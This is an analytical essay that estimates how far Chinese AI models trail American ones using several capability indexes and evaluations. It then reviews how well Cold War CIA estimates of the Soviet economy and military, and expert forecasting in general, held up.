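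CAISI then puts abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. CAISI also plots the best models of each country by release date and draws a trend line through each set. The American line reaches a given score about 8 months before the Chinese one. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8 months earlier.

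### Epoch's index

Epoch AI fits a similar statistical model, but to overall test scores instead of single tasks. It also estimates how sharply each test's scores rise with ability. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. One can measure a Chinese model's lag by looking up when American models reached the same score.

Chinese and American models rarely have exactly the same score, so the estimated gap depends partly on how they are compared. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 when it came out on 20 January 2025. Among the American models Epoch AI lists, o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 had scored 142.7 in December. R1 was 1 month behind when measured against o1, the first American model to beat it, and 4 months behind when measured against o1-mini, the last one it beat. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of about 3 months.

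Epoch AI puts China's average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026.

At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the average gap of 8 points would take seven months to close. The average lag in months can differ from that because it counts the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, while the gap in points measures the distance to the leader's present level. When the leader's score jumps suddenly, the gap in points grows at once but the lag in months doesn't change.

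### Why 3 percent and 8 months can both be true

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on a public leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That sounds like a tie, but CAISI published its estimate of an 8-month lag at about the same time.

The 2.7 percent lead means very little, because the leaderboard's scale has no natural zero. Top scores are around 1,500, so the lead is about 40 points. Adding 1,000 to every score would leave the ranking and the odds unchanged but shrink the lead to 1.6 percent. A 40-point lead means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Both models probably answer many of the voters' questions well.

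Ordinary tests have a different problem, which is that they saturate. The best models get nearly every question right, leaving no room to show a difference between them. The table applies CAISI's formula to a leader 460 points ahead, the lead GPT-5.5 had over DeepSeek V4, and assumes that all the questions in a test are equally hard.

| Test | Follower's score | Leader's score | Difference in points |
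|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly saturated | 97% | 99.8% | 3 |
| Easy | 90% | 99% | 9 |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 |
| Hard | 10% | 61% | 51 |
| Very hard | 1% | 12% | 11 |

Every row has the same two models and the same time between them. CAISI's real results are similar. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 by an average of 2 points on three mathematics contests, where both scored at least 96 percent, but by 34 points on a programming test and 39 on a hacking test. GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leading models, since all six in Moonshot's comparison scored between 91 and 94 percent.

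A shrinking percentage gap may mean that China is catching up or that the tests are getting too easy for everyone, and the percentages alone can't show which. Bloomberg's analysts put the gap at 6 percent in mid-2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily put it at around 3 percent.

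### Cheaper than what?

Chinese models are usually cheaper, but how much cheaper depends heavily on the comparison. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found that V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, costing from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, an older American flagship that was about as good at hacking, and found that Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference.

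The American flagship is a poor benchmark for price, because companies keep charging a premium for flagships after cheaper models have caught up with them. CAISI's comparison is closer to the choice a careful buyer would face. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin says that for 98 percent of customers, the remaining difference in quality isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. He may be right about customers, but their preferences don't show who will first have a model that can do something new.

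### Objections to CAISI's 8 months

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was 8 months behind, while the tests DeepSeek chose imply 2 months. The difference comes from three of CAISI's nine tests, which covered abstract puzzles, moving software between programming languages, and hacking. On those three, V4 averaged 41 percent and Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, averaged 56. On the other six, V4 averaged 88 percent and Opus 87.

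Two of those three tests are private, so outsiders can't check them, but companies can't train on their questions either. A model that does well on public tests and badly on private ones may have been fitted too closely to the public ones, or it may just be weaker at the particular skills the private ones test. One of the private tests, the set of puzzles, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, rather than from CAISI.

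CAISI's estimate of the lag also depends on how it weights its tests. It gives equal weight to five fields, two of which, hacking and abstract reasoning, contain only one test each. The three tests on which V4 did worst, out of nine, therefore carry half the total weight. CAISI replies that it committed to its tests before seeing any results, which rules out picking them to make V4 look bad. But someone who cares mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably choose other weights and get a shorter lag.

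A deeper problem is that CAISI's formula gives each model a single score for ability. That works well if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. But V4 nearly matches the leaders in mathematics and is far behind in hacking, so its "8 months" is an average of a very short lag and a long one.

A government may not judge its rival's products fairly. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and points out that Artificial Analysis' index shows a steady gap where CAISI's chart shows a widening one. The suspicion is fair, but CAISI's next major result is evidence against it. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as good overall as an American model from December, a lag of 6 months, and as good at hacking as one from February, a lag of 4 months. UK AISI tested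 GLM-5.2 separately and found a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking. Epoch, which isn't part of any government, puts the average lag at seven months.

I think 8 months was a defensible figure for V4, if a little high for the kinds of work most people use AI for.

### From Kimi K3 to December 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable 5 until early 2027. When the Chinese model K3 appeared in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead gone. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk to perhaps 3 to 5 months, down from 6 to 9. An opinion piece excerpted by OODA Loop called K3 a good model but not a frontier one.

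scaling01's analysis explains much of this spread. On Artificial Analysis' index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of that index's weight is on short programming problems and on tasks where the model acts as an agent, which are K3's strengths. On Epoch's index, which scaling01 had to estimate from early results, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. It did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, than an American model that was seven months old.

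The first official evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, the best American models ran their own code on the target in about 20 of 41 cases, and K3 never did. The testers gave no overall lag in months. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference.

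Chinese companies then released fast, cheap models but no flagships for about three months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng, describes how people began to ask whether Chinese models were finished.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored higher on Artificial Analysis' index than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in September. It was then about 3 points behind the best closed model. By early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it was 11 to 12 points behind, presumably because of newer American models, so reports of the gap can be out of date within six weeks.

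The best recent evidence is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's best model of June. That is a lag of a little over four months, and UK AISI concludes that the gap in hacking has stayed about the same since July. For public models across all subjects, 4 to 7 months seems a reasonable estimate. Ahmed warned in November that the gap could widen to nine months, but K3.1 Pro's results don't yet support that forecast.

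### Models that nobody outside can test

Every figure so far is based on the date a company released a model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. When the company announced it six weeks later, only selected organisations could use it. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from the spring, put the gap at under 2 months for public models and about 6 months if Mythos was included.

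Chinese companies may hold models back too, though according to a guess in the post, Moonshot released its spring model within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If American companies start waiting longer to release models, for safety or legal reasons, the gap between public models will shrink even if Chinese companies aren't catching up. scaling01 suspects this was part of what happened in July.

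Nobody outside the companies can correct for this properly, because the six weeks is a known delay for one model and there could be longer delays that nobody has disclosed.

### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

Test scores may also understate how far behind Chinese companies are in building models on their own, because of distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. Chris McGuire tells the Council on Foreign Relations that this lets companies skip much of the expensive part of training at almost no cost, and notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. The Chinese government calls the accusations of distillation baseless.

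In Interconnects' view, distillation contributed relatively little to K3, and Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credits talent and resources for much of the model's success. Moonshot points to changes in K3's design, which it could not have copied from another model's answers. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences.

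That last argument is decent but not conclusive. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so most of the work predates the new defences, and no outsider knows how well those defences work. K3's claim to be Claude is also weak evidence, since the internet contains a lot of Claude's writing. Distillation could explain why K3 was so uneven, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests, because a distilled model learns most about the subjects its developers query most often. A Chinese flagship trained from scratch in 2027 would be a better test, since it should be further behind than K3 was if distillation matters a lot.

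A company that depends on its rival's outputs can follow closely but will struggle to overtake it, and it loses access to those outputs if the rival stops releasing its best models.

### One good model or a million copies

Tests usually measure what one copy of a model can do. A country's benefit from AI also depends on how many copies it can run, and China's chip shortage affects that number more than it affects test results. After launching K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers combined, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

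Low demand has partly hidden this problem. Interconnects points out that Chinese companies had fewer customers to serve, so they could use more of their chips for training. Gaining customers could therefore slow their progress, because it would leave fewer chips for training the next model. Releasing the weights helps, since foreign customers can then run the model on their own chips.

### Opposite lessons from DeepSeek R1

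People had a similar debate before K3, in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, and it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

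Some people concluded that the American lead in chips mattered much less than they had thought, and that export controls had failed or had even pushed Chinese engineers to be more efficient. The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who like Andreessen had money at stake, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argued that the cost of a given level of ability had been falling quickly for years, that DeepSeek was roughly on that trend, and that export controls now mattered more, because whoever had more chips could use the same methods on a larger scale.

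DeepSeek's R1 couldn't settle the argument over how much chips matter, because both sides could explain how a company with few chips had built an efficient model. One side could say that chips matter less than people think, and the other that chips matter a great deal but methods are improving for everyone. The two sides would expect different results later. If chips were the limit, DeepSeek should have fallen back as American companies scaled up the new method.

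DeepSeek has since fallen further behind. Its R1 model was about 3 months behind on Epoch's index, but in December 2025 its V3.2 model scored about the same as a Google model from March, a lag of 8 months. Interconnects explains that DeepSeek had been unusually quick to switch to reasoning models, which gave it a one-off advantage.

But K3 then showed that some people had taken this lesson too far. A week before its release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Experts split over K3 as they had before. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, while scaling01 concluded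 that China had not caught up and wasn't on course to. One model is weak evidence about a trend, and most of these experts came away more convinced of their existing views.

### If AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their own research. If that effect grows, a stable lag will be much less reassuring to whoever is behind, or to anyone who treats a small gap as a sign of parity.

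The frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so a country 6 months behind trails by 7 points. If the pace doubles and the lag stays at 6 months, the capability gap will double to 14 points.

The lag may also change. Suppose AI helps the leader get from level A to level B in 6 months, while a follower with fewer chips reaches A 6 months after the leader and then needs 12 months to reach B. When the leader reaches B, the follower is just reaching A, so analysts who look back will correctly report a lag of 6 months. But the lag at B will be 12 months, and analysts can't measure that by looking back until the follower gets there, long after the information would have been useful.

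China's record of responding to faster progress is mildly encouraging. The frontier began to move 90 percent faster around April 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese companies sped up too. They also followed the leap in hacking ability that began with Mythos Preview in April 2026. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, K3.1 Pro reached Mythos Preview's level in under 7 months, less than the 8.6 months scaling01 projected for Moonshot across all subjects.

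In both cases, though, the follower could study or use much of what the leader had done. Reasoning models were on sale within months, and DeepSeek published its own method. A speed-up from running thousands of copies of an unreleased model inside one company would be harder to imitate. So a stable lag is a fair guide to when China will match a model that Americans can already buy, but it is of little use for predicting what happens after one country's AI starts doing most of its research.

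Published estimates of Kimi K3's lag range from 1.5 to 11 months, counting from Mythos Preview's announcement. About two-fifths of that range arises because the two indexes cover different skills. Converting scores into months adds less than a tenth. The remaining half comes from how progress is projected, since the 11-month estimate depends on extending a trend to a level that no Chinese model had reached. This breakdown leaves out the effect of unreleased models, on which data are poor. They added six weeks in the one well-documented case and could add more. Future choices explain little of today's gap, but decisions about model releases, distillation and chips could easily change next year's by several months.

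## What the record of forecasting rivals shows

It is too early to judge most forecasts about China, but American forecasts about earlier rivals can be compared with what happened. The Soviet Union is the best-documented case, because the CIA estimated its economy and military spending for about forty years and has since released much of that work.

### How the CIA measured the Soviet economy

The Soviet government published few economic statistics and exaggerated growth in those it did publish, so from the 1950s the CIA built its own accounts of Soviet gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP. Former CIA economist James Noren explains in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that analysts searched Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers for usable figures. They first tried to add up spending and remove inflation, but this mostly failed. They then estimated the real growth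 of each sector, such as industry, farming or transport, and combined the estimates, weighting each sector by its size.

The CIA used growth accounting for its projections. A December 1954 paper projected that Soviet GNP would grow either 4.2 or 5.2 percent a year from 1953 to 1975, with the higher rate expected if Soviet leaders held back consumption and invested more. In 1982 the CIA calculated that growth over those years had been 5.1 percent a year.

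That is very good for a 22-year forecast, but the CIA was evaluating its own forecast, and it kept revising its figures for the past. In *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (2014), the political scientist Marc Trachtenberg compares three rounds of the CIA's estimates.

| Soviet growth, % a year | 1951–55 | 1956–60 | 1961–65 | 1966–70 | 1971–75 | Late 1970s | 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
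| Estimated in 1967 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 4.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Estimated in 1982 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3.0 | – |
| Estimated in 1990 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Growth from 1951 to 1975 averaged about 4.6 percent on the 1990 figures, midway between the two projections. But the estimate of growth in the early 1950s had fallen by almost 2 percentage points since 1967, more than the difference between the projections, so the CIA was less certain about past growth than its forecast for the next two decades suggested.

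The CIA's later projections were too high. In 1977 it thought growth could reach 3 to 3.5 percent a year in the early 1980s if things went well, and in 1979 its model gave 2.5 percent. The 1990 estimate for those years is 1.8 percent. Even so, many academics in the late 1970s thought the agency was too gloomy.

### Pricing Soviet forces in dollars

The CIA estimated Soviet military spending by counting soldiers, ships and missiles and working out what each would cost. *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1966-76* (CIA, 1977) estimates what it would cost to build and man the Soviet force in the United States and run it as the Soviets did. The estimate for 1976 was $118 billion, about 40 percent more than the $84 billion the United States spent.

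This method overstates the spending of a military that uses a lot of labour. The Soviet Union had many soldiers partly because it paid them very little, but the CIA priced each of them at American rates, and manpower came to about 40 percent of its estimate of Soviet spending. The CIA knew about this problem and also made the comparison in rubles, which reduced the Soviet lead in spending from 40 percent to 25 percent. PPP estimates of China's military spending have the same problem.

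RAND economist Abraham Becker told Congress in *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (1980) that a more detailed ruble comparison would probably shrink the Soviet lead further. Such a comparison was hard to make because some American weapons were beyond what Soviet factories could produce and so had no ruble price. But cheap soldiers don't explain the whole lead, since the Soviet effort in 1976 was still about 30 percent larger with personnel costs left out on both sides.

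The choice of prices mattered even more for the whole economy. Soviet GNP in 1955 was 53 percent of America's at dollar prices and 27 percent at ruble prices. The CIA usually quoted the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which was 38 percent.

### The 1976 revision

Dollar costs don't measure how heavy a burden the military was on the Soviet economy. For that, the CIA had to work out what Moscow paid in rubles. It rarely knew a weapon's ruble price, so it converted the dollar price, mostly using ruble-dollar price ratios for similar civilian goods.

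Suppose a tank would cost $500,000 to build in America and the ratio is 0.4 rubles to the dollar. The CIA would estimate the tank's cost at 200,000 rubles. If the correct ratio is 0.8, the tank really cost 400,000 rubles, and the Soviet economy gave up twice as much as the CIA estimated to make the same tank.

CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending* had put military and space spending at about 28 billion rubles in 1974. In May 1976 the agency announced a figure of 50 to 55 billion for 1975, about twice its earlier estimate for that year. It also raised its estimate of the military's share of GNP from under 8 percent to between 11 and 13 percent. According to Noren, about 90 percent of the increase came from a better understanding of prices and costs, and only a little from discovering larger programmes.

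*The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), a Business Week article, attributes the change to secret Soviet assessments of defence costs, which two American analysts had obtained. It also doubts the CIA's explanation that Soviet arms factories were about half as efficient as the agency had thought. That would double the cost of weapons, but the agency's estimate for weapons and military construction had risen almost fourfold, from 5.5 billion rubles to 21 billion. Some critics suspected that the CIA had also underestimated the number or quality of the weapons. Quality is more plausible, because satellites could count missile silos but couldn't see inside a tank.

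### Was the CIA's work a failure?

In 1990 and 1991, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who wanted to abolish the CIA, argued that the agency had for decades greatly overestimated both the size and the growth of the Soviet economy. He also argued that the United States had gone into debt to arm itself against a country that was falling apart.

Trachtenberg rejects most of this. The charge fits the late 1950s, when the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, warned that Soviet industry was growing 8 or 9 percent a year and would narrow the gap dangerously by 1970. But in January 1964 the CIA announced that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 percent in the previous two years, and by 1966 its leading expert on the Soviet economy, Rush Greenslade, was calling the slowdown a well-known story. He wrote that most analysts had expected some slowdown, but that "the suddenness of the change, like a horse going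 lame", had surprised many of them.

The CIA's estimates of the Soviet economy's size are harder to defend. It put Soviet GNP at 55 percent of America's in 1983, while warning that this was an upper bound because it couldn't fully allow for the poor quality of Soviet goods. Noren thinks realistic corrections might bring a ratio of 50 percent down to 40 percent but no lower. Charles Wolf of RAND, commenting on Noren's paper, said the true figure was never above 30 percent. A committee of outside economists that reviewed the CIA's work for Congress found most of the growth reports accurate and timely, but thought the defence estimates rested on thin data and the dollar comparisons were misleading.

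The worst mistake was about politics. A CIA paper from July 1984 correctly forecast Soviet growth of 2 percent or less, but gave a low chance that the slowdown would lead by 1990 to widespread unrest, significant liberalisation or leaders with different foreign policy aims. Mikhail Gorbachev took power eight months later. Becker's defence is that nobody could have known when a leader willing to risk real reform would appear. That excuses the failure to predict Gorbachev, but the same uncertainty was a reason not to predict so confidently that little would change.

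### Bombers, missiles and Team B

American forecasts of Soviet weapons were often much further off. The first four rows of the table come from Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The forecast in the last row is from Team B, a panel of outside critics, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1993).

| Weapon | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700 to 800 (forecast in 1955–57) | at most 150, plus 50 tankers |
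| Medium bombers | about 700 by 1958 (forecast in 1954–57) | more than 1,400 by 1960 |
| Intercontinental missiles | up to 500 by mid-1961 (forecast in 1957) | 4 |
| Shorter-range missile launchers | 250 by mid-1961, then no more (forecast in 1960) | 709 by 1964 |
| Backfire bombers | perhaps 500 by early 1984 (forecast in 1976) | about 235 |

The supposed Soviet leads in heavy bombers and intercontinental missiles became known as the bomber gap and the missile gap. The missile gap began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. According to CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), analysts had good evidence about the tests but almost none about production. They decided that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles didn't mean there were none. In fact, Soviet leaders had chosen to build only a handful of their clumsy first model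 and wait for a better one. CIA (1975) attributes the dispute to an information gap, which satellite photographs and other secret sources closed in late 1961.

The public also misread many of the figures. As the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains, until 1960 the official numbers showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, but people took them as forecasts of how many it would build. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

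The table shows that Americans overestimated the Soviet weapons that could reach America and underestimated those that threatened Europe and Asia. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. American planners cared most about intercontinental war, but Soviet planners were at least as worried about the American and allied forces near their borders.

Team B, a group of outside experts, made the opposite complaint about mirror-imaging. The CIA's director, George Bush, let them review the secret evidence in 1976, and the Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims. The panel's main charge, as summarised in the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, was that analysts assumed Soviet leaders dreaded nuclear war as much as Americans did. Team B believed Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win one. Its views influenced later official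 estimates, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Garthoff's later conclusion that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong. A Senate committee report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, is less harsh. It credits the panel with some valid technical points but criticizes the selection of members from only one part of the range of opinion.

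Team B wrote that it was studying what the Russians were striving for, without judging their chances of success. This was a deeper weakness in its method, because it makes it easy to see a master plan behind every new weapon. Pavel Podvig, who has studied Soviet records, concluded that the build-up came mainly from inertia in the arms industry and the lack of any way to restrain it, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008).

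Team B still has defenders, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of its report. Soviet officers did plan to win a nuclear war if one broke out, as the defenders say. American officials did too, so such plans are weak evidence that a government wants a war. *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, a 1986 article defending the panel, cites an American official who said that anyone in his position who didn't prepare to prevail deserved to be impeached.

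### Predictions of overtaking and of collapse

The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, for decades the best-known textbook in the subject, said the Soviet economy might overtake America's between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition changed the range to 2002 to 2012, so the earliest date was still 22 years away, compared with 23 in 1961.

Forecasts that the Soviet economy would catch up with America's were wrong because they assumed it would keep growing faster by the same margin. The arithmetic was correct, since an economy half the size of its rival and growing 3 percentage points faster catches up in about 24 years. But on the CIA's figures, Soviet GNP rose only from 49 percent of America's in 1960 to 55 percent in 1983.

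Japan was the next candidate. In *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), the futurist Herman Kahn expected it to pass the United States in income per person around 1990 and perhaps in total output around 2000. By the figures Trachtenberg cites, Japan's economy grew 12.2 percent a year in the five years before Kahn wrote and 5.0 percent a year in the next five. Worry about Japan peaked in the late 1980s, when Japanese companies were buying American landmarks and share prices in Tokyo tripled in four years. Share prices then fell by more than 60 percent between the end of 1989 and August 1992, and Japan's economy has grown about 1 percent a year since.

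Whether Kahn was wrong about income per person depends on how incomes are converted. Japan passed the United States in the late 1980s and stayed ahead for over a decade at market exchange rates, but it never caught up at purchasing power parity. Japan's total output in dollars peaked at a little over 70 percent of America's in 1995, when the yen was very strong, and is now about a seventh.

Forecasts of China's collapse have failed in the other direction. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer Gordon Chang gave the Communist government five years, perhaps ten. He was right that the state banks were full of bad loans, and he expected membership of the World Trade Organization to expose China's weak companies. Instead, the government took over many of the bad loans, and exports boomed. In December 2011, Chang wrote that he had been only slightly early, and predicted a collapse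 in 2012. The political scientist David Shambaugh wrote in 2015 that the endgame of Communist rule had begun, but he gave no date, so his forecast is hard to test.

These failed predictions don't show that China is stable. If the chance of collapse were 10 percent a year, the government would have had about a 7 percent chance of surviving the 25 years since Chang's book. At 2 percent a year, it would have had a 60 percent chance. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of 10 percent, but hardly any evidence against one of 2 percent. The Soviet Union also outlived many predictions of its end before it collapsed in 1991.

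### Why people with the same facts disagree

In 1976 the CIA doubled its ruble estimate of Soviet defense spending. Becker describes how hawks took this as proof that Moscow was determined to achieve military superiority. Congressman Les Aspin took the same revision as a sign that the Soviets could hardly expand further without "pushing their people to the wall". Both conclusions make sense, because the hawks were asking how much Moscow was willing to spend and Aspin was asking how much more it could afford.

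Forecasters also choose different reference classes, the sets of past cases they treat as comparable. Those who compare China with South Korea and Taiwan will expect a gentle slowdown. A comparison with the Soviet Union, another one-party state that invested heavily for shrinking returns, suggests a sharper one, because Soviet growth fell from almost 5 percent to under 2 percent in about ten years. China resembles both, so we can't tell from the facts which comparison is right, and averaging several classes is safer than relying on one.

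Forecasters are slow to change their first impressions. According to the CIA's history of the missile gap, the estimators intended to adjust their figures gradually. They first projected that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles in mid-1961, then lowered the projection to 140 to 200. In September 1961 they estimated 10 to 25, which was still too high. A forecaster who uses all the evidence should revise upwards about as often as downwards, because any change they can already foresee belongs in the current forecast. Several revisions in the same direction suggest that each was too small.

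Organisations have reasons to revise their estimates slowly. "If you change every year, people are going to start criticizing," a CIA official told Business Week. After the 1976 revision, the agency kept reporting that Soviet military spending was growing 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1983 it announced that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976.

Analysts of China are prone to mirror-imaging too. One argument against Rhodium Group's low estimate of growth in 2025 is that Beijing would have spent its whole budget if growth had halved. This assumes that Beijing would respond to a slump as most governments would. It may, but Xi Jinping could dislike stimulus more than he fears slow growth.

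Many forecasters gain from a particular answer. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force. In June 1961 it still expected up to 1,450 launchers by mid-1966, a number the Soviets reached in 1971. The Army and Navy gave lower estimates and were nearer the truth, but they also had a motive, because they competed with the Air Force for money. A motive alone therefore doesn't show that a forecast is wrong.

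Commercial incentives are less visible. A book called *The Coming Collapse of China* will outsell one that predicts a slow decline. A bank that hopes to do business in Beijing has a reason to discourage its economists from criticizing China. AI companies can cite China's strength to argue for lighter regulation, or for tighter controls on the chips their Chinese competitors need.

Political pressure can push an estimate up or down. In the 1970s, conservatives accused the CIA of hiding the Soviet threat, while critics on the left accused it of inflating the threat to help the Pentagon. Noren recalls that senior people in the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted the 1983 finding that Soviet weapons purchases were flat, because President Reagan's arms build-up was gathering speed. When Soviet spending fell later in the decade, officials lost interest in the dollar comparisons and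 the CIA dropped them. In China, political pressure falls mainly on people who make pessimistic forecasts.

Outsiders have also lost access to Chinese data and people. China expelled more than a dozen American journalists in 2020. In 2023 China's main database of academic papers cut off many foreign universities from parts of its collection, and after youth unemployment reached a record high, the statistics bureau stopped publishing the rate for several months. The number of Americans studying in China fell from more than 11,000 in 2018–19 to a few hundred in 2022–23, so fewer future analysts will have lived there.

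When analysts have less evidence, they rely more on what they already believe. Émigrés can supply some of the missing evidence, but experts may discount them as bitter. Becker thought American specialists had made this mistake with Soviet émigrés' accounts of the economy.

### How well experts forecast

Famous failures are a biased sample, because people forget the forecasts that came true. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, ran a fairer test. From the 1980s to 2003 he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people whose work involved commenting or advising on politics and economics. The experts typically gave a probability to each of three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock could then check whether outcomes they called 80 percent likely happened about 80 percent of the time.

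*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the average expert did about as well as random guessing and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts were wrong about roughly 15 percent of the events they considered impossible and about a quarter of those they considered certain. Specialists did no better than well-informed people from other fields.

Forecasters' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their politics or qualifications. Tetlock borrowed a distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones, and found that foxes forecast more accurately. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field, where they knew enough to explain away contrary evidence. When their forecasts failed, experts often said they had been nearly right or just early, as Chang did in 2011.

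Tetlock's next project showed that forecasters can improve. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a tournament with about 500 questions on world events. It scored forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always saying 50 percent scores 0.25.

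Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and beat the tournament's control group by about 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. About an hour of training in probability made people roughly 10 percent more accurate. Working in teams also helped, as did giving more weight to forecasts from people with good records. The project also moved the crowd's average forecast further from 50 percent, because if ten people each have different evidence and each says 70 percent, their combined evidence justifies a forecast above 70 percent.

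These methods depend on quick feedback, and most of the questions closed within a year. Forecasters can't get that feedback on questions about 2050. In Tetlock's earlier data, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. If one forecaster gives a 1 percent yearly chance of an invasion of Taiwan and another gives 3 percent, both will probably look right for many years.

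Some long-range questions are easier to forecast than others. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. This is probably because a nuclear programme takes many years and leaves traces, while a state can break up in months. By the same logic, experts should be better at forecasting China's workforce or shipyards than its politics.

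### Which lessons carry over to China

China is easier to measure than the Soviet Union was. The CIA had to buy Soviet goods and ask American manufacturers what the goods were worth. Chinese cars and phones are sold to foreign customers, who can judge them directly, and analysts can check China's trade records against those of other countries. China also publishes far more data than the Soviet Union did, and anyone can download and test many of its AI models. Estimates of the size of China's economy are very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of three, as Moynihan alleged the Soviet estimates were.

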